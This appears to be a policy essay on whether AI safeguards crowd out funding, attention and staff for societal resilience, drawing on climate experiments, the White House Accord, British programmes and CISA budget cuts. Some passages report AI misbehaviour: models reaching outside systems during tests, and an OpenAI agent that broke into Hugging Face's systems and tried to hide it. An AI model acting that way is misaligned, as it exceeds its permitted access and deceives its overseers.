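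Other researchers gave 2,509 Americans a balanced account of geoengineering, a message about cutting emissions, both, or neither. The geoengineering account did not significantly change support for climate policies. But it made people less confident that technology could solve the problem without large cuts in emissions, and more worried that failing to make those cuts would lead to the use of harmful, unproven technologies. Both changes fit the salience hypothesis, but they were too small or too indirect to affect which policies people supported.

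*Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* tested groups in a game where they could cut emissions and deploy geoengineering, and found no evidence of moral hazard. A Facebook experiment that reached about 340,000 people found little effect either way, except when the messages or the people delivering them were extreme.

Earlier results were more varied. As Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo recount, one American study found that reading about geoengineering reduced support for cutting emissions, while another found that it increased support for a carbon tax. In the first study, support fell when people read a very optimistic account that suggested little else would be needed, but not when they read a more moderate one.

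The climate experiments suggest that a remedy weakens support for another when it sounds cheap, safe and sufficient. The green energy nudge fitted that description, but spraying particles into the sky sounds risky even to people who favour research on it. The nudge experiments also asked people to decide on both remedies, while most of the geoengineering experiments only gave them something to read, so being offered an easier option at the moment of choice may explain part of the difference in results.

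News about AI safeguards can be a warning or a reassurance. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model, it also warned the public by saying the model was too good at hacking for general release. An announcement that a new filter blocks nearly all dangerous requests is much more reassuring. If people react as they did in the climate experiments, news that warns them should do little harm to support for resilience and might increase it, while news that reassures them could reduce it.

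### The finite pool of worry

The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis holds that people can worry about only so much at once, so when one concern grows, others shrink. Psychologists developed it to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. Research after the 2008 recession supported it, finding that economic trouble displaced concern about climate change.

The Covid-19 pandemic was a harder test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British people in April 2019 and June 2020. The survey used four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, and three did not change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness for them and their families, fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. Even during lockdown, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future,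 while 33% chose Covid.

Evensen and colleagues acknowledge that other events, including school strikes and the Australian wildfires, may have kept worry about the climate high. They also counted posts on Twitter, where the pandemic clearly reduced discussion of the climate even though people were as worried as before. The share of British posts that mentioned "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% in the months after.

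Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, also found that as attention to Covid rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about it did not. They suggest that people have a finite pool of attention, and find only limited evidence for a finite pool of worry. The wider evidence is mixed. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites research in which worry about the climate fell during armed conflicts.

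The distinction between worry and attention matters for AI because the two affect resilience differently. People who worry about AI-assisted attacks have a reason to support both safeguards and resilience, since both address the same danger. *Credible Threat*, a study of how people perceived Covid and climate change, found that those who saw a greater threat were also more likely to support government spending on research to reduce it. This was only a correlation, but it suggests that support for funding protection could last even when nobody is talking about it.

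Attention is harder to share than concern. A newspaper that runs a long article about a model's refusals has less room that day for water utilities, and a researcher who spends a year on filters cannot spend it on disease monitoring. Resilience can therefore get less attention, including from experts, even if public concern stays stable.

### How resilience became a research priority

Experts' attention has recently moved towards resilience. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers, developers and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical research on AI safety. The meeting produced the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which adds societal resilience to the three research areas in the 2025 edition: assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling them after release.

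Its reason is that "harm prevention efforts alone are insufficient", as growing numbers of incidents show. It cites AI-assisted cyberattacks and sexual abuse images, and models with dangerous biological and chemical capabilities whose safeguards people can consistently bypass. It also estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the leading ones, and argues that resilience research is essential because misuse of open-weight models is so hard to prevent.

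This counts against the simplest version of crowding out, in which experts who work on safeguards lose interest in everything else. Many of the contributors work for AI developers or for government institutes that test models. They added resilience without dropping prevention. The document still calls for better filters and for safeguards that are harder to remove from open-weight models.

But the stated reason is that prevention failed, not that it was in place. If incidents had been rare, the contributors might have given resilience no more attention than before. That would have been sensible if safeguards were stopping most attacks, but a mistake if attacks were succeeding unnoticed or a new kind of attack was about to appear. The evidence is therefore compatible with a milder form of crowding out, in which safeguards draw attention away from resilience for as long as they seem to work.

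Some of the incidents were also not failures of safeguards, because they involved open-weight models, which had weak safeguards or none that lasted. More capable models and wider use would have increased the number of incidents whatever developers did, and could have drawn experts towards prevention and resilience at the same time.

Safeguards can draw attention to resilience more directly when they include monitoring. The Consensus cites Anthropic's report that in September 2025 it detected and blocked an attempt to use Claude for automated cyberattacks. If Anthropic had not been monitoring its users' accounts, the people who set research priorities might never have learned of the attempt, even if Claude had refused to help.

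The new category is also broader than resilience, defined as steps taken outside the model, because it includes AI companies' monitoring of their users, which is a safeguard, and technical standards for identifying AI agents. The part on responding to incidents and hardening society, which includes faster software repairs and DNA synthesis screening, takes up little more than a page of the main report. The contributors did not all agree on how to rank the priorities, and they left policy research out of scope. The report could still influence which projects get funded, since one of its stated aims is to inform research funding.

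## Why governments act on AI companies before they fund preparedness

Experts can easily add resilience to a list of research priorities, but a government that wants hospitals and utilities to be ready for AI-assisted attacks has to find money, staff and legislative time. In 2026 the US government obtained safety promises from six AI companies, while it offered hospitals and utilities mostly guidance, shared tools and coordination. The promises may have replaced better preparation, or the preparation may have been missing for reasons that predate them.

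### The parts of a response

Institutional response capacity is the ability of public bodies, and the organisations they serve, to notice a harm and deal with it. Suppose criminals use an AI agent to lock the patient records of small hospitals. Early warning requires someone to watch for such attacks and recognise that odd failures in three towns have the same cause. Through incident reporting, the first victims give the details to an agency that can alert other hospitals. Someone also needs clear authority to act, for instance to make hospitals disconnect from a shared supplier, because an agency that must first find out whether it may give the order will lose hours. Trained staff must carry out the order, perhaps at night. Recovery plans let doctors work on paper while technicians restore the records from backups.

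The value of each part depends on the others. If each of the five works 80% of the time, independently of the rest, and the response fails whenever any part fails, the response will succeed only 33% of the time. Perfecting one part raises this to 41%. An agency that improves only its own part will therefore gain little, although the same improvement would be worth much more if the other parts already worked.

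Software repair is a current example. According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, new AI models abruptly increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Warnings about so many vulnerabilities help only organisations with staff to install the repairs.

The work of preparedness is also spread across many people and organisations. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that individuals, firms, infrastructure operators and local, state and national governments can all add to resilience. The precedents are civil defence and the preparations against terrorism after the September 2001 attacks.

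### Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation

In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments have not already built resilience mostly because it requires so many people to cooperate. A government must pass laws, allocate money, get agencies to work together, set up early warning systems, and quickly pass information to the organisations that need it. They think the US federal government is bad at all of this because, over several decades, it has accumulated procedure and veto points (places where someone can block a decision).

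Controls on AI companies avoid most of these obstacles, partly because they apply to only a few companies. The president can impose some controls alone, for instance under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the executive powers over private industry for national defence. Kapoor and Narayanan add that such controls are "morally satisfying", since the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risk.

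American policymakers tried to control technology long before chatbots became a concern. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and proposed that companies give officials a built-in way to read private messages. Courts and later administrations undid the encryption rules.

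In this account, weak resilience mostly leads to controls, rather than the other way round. A government that cannot organise a broad defence is tempted by a narrow one, and Kapoor and Narayanan warn that policymakers who fail to invest in resilience may later be forced into harsher controls. Countries with strict controls could therefore have poor resilience even if the controls had not displaced any resilience work, so simply comparing countries would exaggerate crowding out.

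The slow progress of American rules on incident reporting fits the explanation well. In March 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had to write the detailed rules, proposed them in 2024, and operators were still preparing for them in September 2026. Safeguards on AI models probably didn't cause this delay, since drafting rules and consulting on them ordinarily takes time. Congress did pass the law, however, which counts slightly against Kapoor and Narayanan's pessimism.

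Some of their own evidence also fits poorly with the idea that controls on a few companies are politically easy. They point out that people on both sides of the debate favour transparency and auditing requirements and legal protection for safety researchers, yet they had seen no concrete federal action on any of these measures, which are aimed largely at AI companies. If such controls were easy in general, at least one of these should have passed. Measures seem to be easy when the executive can take them without Congress and without new money, whether they concern AI companies or hospitals.

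The June executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) supports this version. It directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. It also gives agencies six tasks on cyber defence, most due within 30 days. CISA is to issue directives to civilian agencies and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. The Treasury is to form a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

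So the executive acted on both companies and preparedness in one order, and neither half includes anything that would need Congress. The order rules out compulsory licensing of models and provides no new money for its cyber defence tasks. Officials only have to check whether existing grant programmes have funds for developers of AI tools that find vulnerabilities. Such tools are useful, but a hospital still has to pay someone to fix the flaws they find in its software.

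### Public goods and forgetful voters

An older explanation from economists is that preparedness is weak because much of it is a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay for it. Suppose a warning centre for 100 hospitals would cost $20 million a year and save each hospital $1 million. The total benefit is five times the cost, but no hospital will spend $20 million to save $1 million. Even if the centre asks each hospital for only $200,000, a manager may hope the other 99 will pay, since a centre that stops an attack early protects everyone.

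Jackson gives a reason to think the problem is less severe. If accidents and misuse become a normal part of life with AI, a firm or country that copes well with them could keep more of AI's benefits and overtake one that adopted it sooner. That gives it a selfish reason to invest in resilience. This argument applies better to a hospital's own backups than to a shared warning centre. Firms also don't seem to have acted on this incentive much. Jackson cites a Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which only one in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

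The theory of public goods explains why preparedness is low, but not why governments turn to AI companies first. Safeguards are partly a public good too, because a developer that blocks an attack protects hospitals that pay it nothing. The theory therefore predicts too little of both safeguards and preparedness. Explaining why controls on companies come first still requires something like Kapoor and Narayanan's account of who has to agree and who pays.

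Governments fail to fund preparedness even though paying for public goods is a large part of their job. Elections may be one reason. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra combined county-level data on natural disasters, federal spending on them, and votes in US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

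A president who wants votes therefore has more reason to pay for relief after a flood than for preparation before it. The $15 figure comes from natural disasters and is weak evidence of the return on preparing for AI-assisted attacks, where the measures are less proven. The political incentive is probably similar, though, because people can see a relief payment but can't tell whether a hospital avoided an attack through good preparation or luck.

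A public promise by famous companies is also easy to see and costs taxpayers almost nothing. Healy and Malhotra did not study regulation, but if voters respond to visible action, a politician has good reason to prefer the promise, whether or not it affects preparedness.

Governments neglected pandemic preparedness long before AI models had safeguards. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, complained in *A World at Risk* of "a cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments spent heavily during an outbreak and lost interest once it ended.

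Britain's experience also suggests that veto points only partly explain why governments delay funding preparedness. A British government with a majority in Parliament can usually pass its laws and budgets, so it faces far fewer obstacles than an American president. Yet Britain's public inquiry into Covid-19 concluded in 2024 that the country had been badly prepared and had planned for the wrong pandemic, influenza.

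The same inquiry describes something much closer to crowding out. In 2018 and 2019 the government paused some of its work on pandemic preparedness because it needed the officials for the more urgent job of planning to leave the European Union without a deal. The two jobs competed for experienced staff rather than directly for money.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 six AI companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. The heads or senior executives of Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta signed for their companies. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure the models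 do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it independently. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The Accord followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside systems during tests, as Mascellino (2026) recounts in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It created no new legal requirements. Deadlines followed only on 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards in place, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according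 to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

All of this happens inside the companies. Neither the reported text of the Accord nor the December commitments offer anything to hospitals or utilities. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, mentions security outside the companies only once, when it reports that officials and companies repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

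Looking at the Accord alone would be unfair to the administration, however, since the June order had already dealt with some of the defences outside. Set against the five parts of a response, the two documents cover quite different ground:

| Part of a response | June 2026 order | September 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | A clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws and the repairs | Companies monitor their own models |
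| Incident reporting | No new duty to report attacks | Safety teams and auditors report to the company's board |
| Authority to act | CISA issues binding directives to civilian federal agencies | The board committee sees that the company fixes problems |
| Trained staff | The government widens its hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Companies form internal safety teams |
| Recovery plans | None specified | None for harm outside the company |

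The gaps in the left-hand column matter most to a small hospital. Neither document gives anyone new power to coordinate hospitals during an attack or requires anyone to help them restore their records afterwards, though other laws may cover some of this.

It is unclear whether the Accord made officials feel that they had done enough. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes two contrasting reactions. David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety and treated the matter as settled. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start". If Sacks's view prevailed, it could weaken the case for spending public money on preparedness, much as the green energy nudge weakened support for a carbon tax. But Sacks was talking about the companies' duties and did not say that hospitals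 could prepare less.

The timing also suggests that the Accord did not cause the neglect, because the administration had proposed cutting CISA's budget months before the companies signed anything. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), the task force that oversees the Accord also had 120 days from early October to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so it could still recommend measures for everyone other than the companies.

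### Resilience inside a model-testing institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023, mainly to test advanced models. If work on models pushed out work on resilience, an organisation like this should be one of the most likely places to see it. But the institute soon started a programme on "systemic" safety, which studies how institutions, infrastructure and other systems can adapt to AI. DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site, reported that the programme was meant to broaden the institute's remit. Shahar Avin, a catastrophic risk researcher at the University of Cambridge, was to lead the programme, with the Alan Turing Institute and the national research funding agency as partners.

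The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* describes the 20 projects the programme has since funded, with seed grants of up to £200,000 each. The institute also lists societal resilience as a separate risk area, alongside cyber misuse, criminal misuse and AI systems that escape control. It uses the term for risks that emerge as advanced AI spreads and interacts with the economy and society, which is not quite the same as the capacity to respond to attacks.

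A model-testing body is well placed to take on resilience work because its staff learn early what new models can do, and it already has a budget and access to ministers. A separate resilience agency would have had to acquire all of these itself. In this case, work on safeguards probably gave resilience work an institutional base that it would otherwise have lacked for some time.

It is still a small research programme. A funded study may show hospitals how to prepare, but it doesn't provide warnings of an attack or staff to help. The institute admits in *Navigating the uncharted* that reliable data are lacking on how people use advanced AI in different sectors, and to what effect. Without such data, it is hard to know which hospitals or utilities need help most. The institute's researchers also have limited hours, like the officials who stopped planning for pandemics, so resilience work and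 model testing could compete for their time even though the institute took on both together.

More practical steps followed in October 2026, when the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced a package of measures jointly with the AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, and the National Cyber Security Centre, which protects British organisations from cyberattacks. The package includes changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents, according to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026).

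Britain only partly fits the pattern of easy controls and difficult preparedness. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, explain that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. Most leading developers are American, so a British minister cannot get their chief executives to sign commitments as easily as a US president can. With less control over the companies, Britain has more reason to prepare for whatever they release. Its resilience work may be due as much to this lack of control as to the institute's good influence.

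### An empty gap or a displaced programme

The Accord crowded out resilience only if it used something that resilience would otherwise have received. It required no legislation, so it used none of Congress's time, and the companies pay for their own teams and auditors. It did take some of the president's and the task force's attention, but that attention might easily have gone to something other than hospitals. The Accord most likely met a need that would otherwise have gone unmet.

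Displacement is more plausible under the June order, because the same agencies have to work on both software flaws and AI models. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA are all involved in the clearinghouse for software flaws, and all three must also help develop the classified tests of AI models and the voluntary framework for developers. Few people understand AI-assisted hacking well enough to do either kind of work. If an agency moved its best analysts from repairing software to testing models, defence would suffer even though the order calls for both.

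Outsiders can't tell whether this transfer of staff has happened. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which advocacy groups sent to President Trump on 9 September 2026, asks for the framework to be made public. Even the published framework would not show how many people worked on it. Staff records would be more useful, especially if they showed who had previously worked on network defence. The transfer might do some good, since analysts who test a model learn which attacks to expect and can warn the clearinghouse.

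The argument that controls displace preparedness is stronger against a permanent, compulsory licensing system than against a two-page voluntary promise, which is what governments have actually tried. A licensing law would compete with preparedness for legislators' time. If it tried to restrict a fixed level of capability, it would also grow more invasive over time, as Toner warns, and could use more of the government's limited capacity each year.

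## Where the money comes from and where it goes

Whether AI safeguards take money from societal resilience depends largely on who pays for each. The companies that signed the White House Accord pay for their own safety teams and auditors, so the Accord takes almost nothing from public budgets. Foundations and finance ministries, however, can spend the same money on testing AI models or on monitoring disease.

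Nobody publishes a full account of funding for either AI safeguards or societal resilience. The public figures mix money spent with money promised, and cash with free use of AI models. Some cover one year and others several.

### AI companies

Leading developers do not appear to publish what their safeguards cost. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that AI companies are investing "substantial resources" in model safety, but he gives no amount. A full figure would include the engineers who build filters, the computing power to run them on every request, the staff who investigate suspicious accounts, and lost sales. For example, when Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected organisations, it gave up whatever other customers would have paid.

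Without data, economists have to assume a figure. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that developers put 50% of their computing power into making AI more capable, 5% into safety research, and the remaining 45% into serving customers. These shares describe a scenario, not any real company. The safety research in the model is also about keeping AI systems under human control, which is only part of what safeguards are for.

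Companies disclose more about what they offer to outsiders. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI announced a $1 billion commitment to help protect essential services. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, the commitment consists of subsidised access to the company's cybersecurity models and products, training, technical support and partnerships. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the programme will start with American organisations, including water utilities, electric grid operators, local governments and community banks.

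This is a pledge, mostly of a service, so it is hard to compare with cash. Suppose OpenAI gives a utility company access to its models with a list price of $100,000. Providing it might cost OpenAI $40,000. If the utility had received $100,000 in cash, it might have spent $10,000 on AI models and the rest on a technician. The headline figure can therefore be well above both what the gift costs OpenAI and what it is worth to the utility.

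Other company contributions are smaller or have no stated dollar value. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs have a programme that aims both to stop people misusing their models and to help governments and scientists respond to outbreaks. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats* reports more than 15 partnerships. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes just over $5 million in grants to 11 organisations in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One grantee is building monitors for AI agents that scheme against their users, and another is using AI to detect biological threats.

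### Foundations

The clearest series of figures comes from a large American funder that supports work on both AI and pandemics. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these totals for the grants it has committed:

| Year | AI safety | Biosecurity | Biosecurity's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 15% |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 16% |
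| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected for the full year | More than $150 million so far | Periods differ |

These are commitments, and grantees may spend the money over several years. For example, a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, runs for three years.

The columns match safeguards and resilience only roughly. The AI column covers technical safety research, security and building up the field. Its largest grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that researches alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Little of the column's money pays for the refusals and filters on today's models. The biosecurity column is probably closer to resilience, but it leaves out cyber defence.

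Other funders also favour AI safety. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigns 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants to AI and 7% to biosecurity, based on each grantee's website. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that another group, Longview, directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 total.

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity linked to the company, includes safeguards in its AI Resilience programme. Zaremba, who leads the programme, wrote in 2026 that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. The programme covers pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people, so the whole sum should not be counted as spending on safeguards alone or on resilience alone.

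The Foundation expects to invest more than $1 billion across all its programmes over one year, and promises $25 billion for AI resilience and medical research in the years ahead. Its resilience work could lose money to medicine as easily as to model safety. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in Foundation grants for scientific datasets, almost as much as the first AI Resilience grants.

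### Britain's October package

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced a set of AI programmes ahead of its annual Budget. The listed items total £621 million, of which £415 million is for security, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). News reports had described more than £600 million for AI security. The rest of the listed funding includes £60 million for a state fund that invests in British AI companies.

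HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) divides the security money among four programmes. The AI Security Institute gets an extra £120 million. A biosecurity initiative gets £165 million, a scheme that uses AI agents to improve cyber defences gets £60 million, and a centre that looks for vulnerabilities in infrastructure gets £70 million. If the institute counts as safeguards and the other three programmes count as resilience, resilience gets £295 million, about two and a half times as much as safeguards. The institute also funds some resilience research, so the true ratio may be slightly higher.

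The biosecurity money includes £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures and £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. OpenAI will add £100 million in computing power and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will add up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support.

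Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that none of the companies' £200 million is cash, and that the government did not say how long its own £100 million has to last. The government's money would provide £50 million a year over two years, a substantial research budget, but £10 million a year over ten. Earlier in October, the chipmaker Nvidia pledged $250 million to British AI safety research, also in computing power.

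The biosecurity money is much more than the government had recently offered innovators. UK Defence Innovation's *Defending against biological threats* describes a competition run for the Cabinet Office, open until June 2026 and offering up to £2 million. But Britain was already paying for biosecurity on a much larger scale, and a lot of spending that would help against an AI-assisted attack has nothing to do with AI. In *Greater security delivered for the British people with record billion-pound investment* (2025), the government announced a national biosecurity centre, citing the poor condition of its animal health laboratories and disease risks that grow as the climate changes.

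### Proposed cuts in the United States

The clearest reductions are in the United States, where the White House proposed in April 2026 to cut the budget of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Sources differ on the size of the cut. The budget summary gives $707 million, while another budget document gives $361 million. CyberScoop (2026) suggests that these two figures use different baselines because Congress had not yet passed the 2026 budget for CISA's parent department. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA's own request would cut $386 million and 867 positions. SiliconANGLE's *White House targets Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency with $707M budget cut* (2026) describes a fall from about $2.9 billion to $2.4 billion, a difference of about $500 million that matches none of the other figures.

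Some of the proposed cuts would directly reduce help for utilities and hospitals. CISA would lose 71 field advisers who help local governments and utilities improve their defences. A $19.3 million cut would remove about 60% of the tests, perhaps 240, in which CISA staff try to break into an infrastructure operator's systems to find weaknesses. A programme that detects intruders on operators' networks would shrink by 75%. The request would also add some things, including 53 state coordinators and $66 million for protecting federal networks.

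The administration's reported reasons for these choices do not include safeguards on AI models. In its budget summary, the administration mainly argues that the proposal "refocuses CISA on its core mission", Cybersecurity Dive reports. It also accuses CISA of censoring Americans when the agency worked with technology companies against misinformation in 2020. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that under the Biden administration CISA denied ever having run censorship programmes. The administration also gives more specific, practical reasons, saying that operators can use free training elsewhere, better technology makes intrusion detection cheaper, and school safety is a job for the states.

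Officials may not state their real reasons, but the timing also suggests that safeguards did not cause the cuts. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that almost 1,000 CISA employees, nearly a third of the workforce, had been fired or had quit since President Trump took office in January 2025. Those losses had already happened, whereas the 2027 budget was still a proposal when *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026) covered it in October. Congress may refuse the proposal. It largely rejected or softened the steep cuts to education and research that the president wanted for 2026, according to Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026).

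Spending on biological preparedness is harder to isolate. The White House (2026) asked for $111.1 billion for the Department of Health and Human Services, $15.8 billion less than in 2026. The department pays for much of the country's epidemic preparation, but its total budget is a poor measure of that work. About a quarter of the proposed cut, for example, would come from ending a $4 billion programme that helps poor households pay their energy bills.

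The same proposal would cut $5 billion from the National Institutes of Health, which funds research on infectious disease along with most other medical research. The White House accuses the institutes of wasteful spending, spreading misleading information and funding risky research, and links them to the Wuhan laboratory that it considers the likely source of Covid-19. Of everything in the budget, this cut comes closest to prevention displacing preparedness, because fear of causing a pandemic becomes a reason to spend less on research that could help fight one. But the White House's concern here is with risks from laboratories rather than from AI models.

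Within the federal budget, preparedness competes much more with defence than with AI safeguards. The White House's *Fiscal Year 2027 Topline* (2026) proposes raising defence spending by 42%, to $1.5 trillion, and presents a $73 billion cut to other spending as a way to hold down the total.

### Payers that fund both

Displacement is easiest where one payer chooses between safeguards and resilience, and several payers do:

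| Payer | Safeguards and model safety | Resilience | Status and form |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not published | $1 billion (2026) | Pledge, mostly subsidised access and services |
| OpenAI Foundation | Part of a programme with over $130 million in grants (2026) | Other parts of the same programme | Grants being finalised |
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million (2025) | $65 million (2025) | Committed grants |
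| British government | £120 million (2026) | £295 million (2026) | Planned public spending; companies add up to £200 million in credits, access and support |

No funder in the table appears to have announced that it moved money from resilience to safeguards. At Coefficient Giving, grants for safeguards and grants for resilience each more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, and both are rising again. Britain also increased its funding for both at the same time. This gives little support to the simplest form of crowding out, in which one budget grows and the other shrinks.

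Funding for resilience could still have grown more slowly than it would have otherwise. Coefficient Giving expects its AI safety grants to rise by about $650 million in 2026. A tenth of that increase would match everything it committed to biosecurity in 2025. The £120 million for Britain's AI Security Institute is nearly twice the package's funding for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. Both funders could have divided the money differently.

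However, dividing the money differently helps only if the side that gets more can use it. Coefficient Giving's update, written by the person who leads its grants for both AI safety and biosecurity, says that staff time is the main thing preventing the organisation from doing more. If biosecurity grants are delayed because too few staff are available to assess them, extra money will not speed them up, but moving a grantmaker over from AI safety might.

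### Alarm as a common cause

Alarming events may also increase spending on both AI safeguards and societal resilience. In July 2026, during a test, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hide what it had done. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said in August it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. In September OpenAI promised $1 billion for other organisations' defences. The breach could have encouraged OpenAI both to improve its own controls and to help outsiders, but it was not the only possible cause, since more than 100 companies had just warned that time was running short to prepare for AI-driven attacks.

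Coefficient Giving says it is spending faster because AI is progressing quickly and experts increasingly expect transformative AI within a few years. It is also preparing for a possible wave of new donations to the fields it funds. Both the urgency and the new donations would tend to increase AI safety and biosecurity grants at the same time, regardless of how funding for one field affects funding for the other.

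When the same event raises spending on both safeguards and resilience, it can hide displacement between them. Suppose a funder spends $100 million a year on resilience and would double that after a frightening incident. The incident also leads it to spend heavily on safeguards, which takes $30 million from the planned increase. Resilience spending would still rise to $170 million, so observers might conclude that spending on safeguards had not reduced it.

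A cleaner test of crowding out would use money given only for safeguards, for reasons unrelated to how alarmed people are. Nvidia's gift of computing power comes somewhat closer, because Nvidia reserved it for AI safety research. Weeks later, Britain increased funding for both its AI Security Institute and resilience. If the gift had let ministers shift their own money, they might have given the institute less and resilience more. But one case without a comparison proves little, and ministers may have settled most of the package before Nvidia made its offer.

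### Why company money rarely reaches a hospital

If a developer stopped paying for a safety filter, the savings would stay in the company. Its managers might buy more chips, hire researchers, cut prices or reduce losses. A hospital would benefit only if the company chose to donate some of the money, which it has no obligation to do. Suppose a developer saves $100 million by weakening its safeguards and gives 1% of that to hospitals. The hospitals gain $1 million, but every organisation the safeguards protected is more exposed.

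Companies also benefit from paying for safeguards in ways they would not from paying for hospital security. A filter protects the developer from scandal, lawsuits and lost customers, while the benefits of a more secure hospital network go mostly to the hospital and its patients.

OpenAI's pledge shows that companies sometimes pay for other organisations' defences, but the form of the support limits how far it can replace public money. Model access can help a utility find its weak points, though it does not pay for a spare pump or a nurse who keeps paper records during an attack. Training and technical support fill some of the gap for as long as OpenAI provides them.

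Grants are much easier to redirect. A foundation that decides against an AI safety project can give the same money to a group that monitors disease. It could also replace some of the work CISA may stop doing. The $19.3 million cut to break-in tests works out to roughly $80,000 a test, and a foundation could pay private firms to do similar ones. The full $19.3 million is less than 2% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

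Governments fall somewhere between companies and foundations in how freely they can shift money. A finance minister can divide a new spending package freely before announcing it. Once departments have their budgets, moving money between them is harder, and in the United States it may need approval from Congress.

### Competition for people

Skilled staff can also move between safeguards and resilience, but their number cannot grow as quickly as funding can. If only 50 people in a country can do a certain job and a new programme hires 10 of them, higher salaries will change who employs them, but there will still be 50 until someone trains more.

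The AI Security Institute advertised for a virologist in *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, which had a September 2026 deadline. Someone who takes that job is no longer available to track outbreaks at a health agency. The new AI Biosecurity Lab will soon be recruiting too, and the government wants it to attract leading technical and scientific talent, as the institute does. The government's resilience programme and its model-testing programme may therefore end up competing for the same people.

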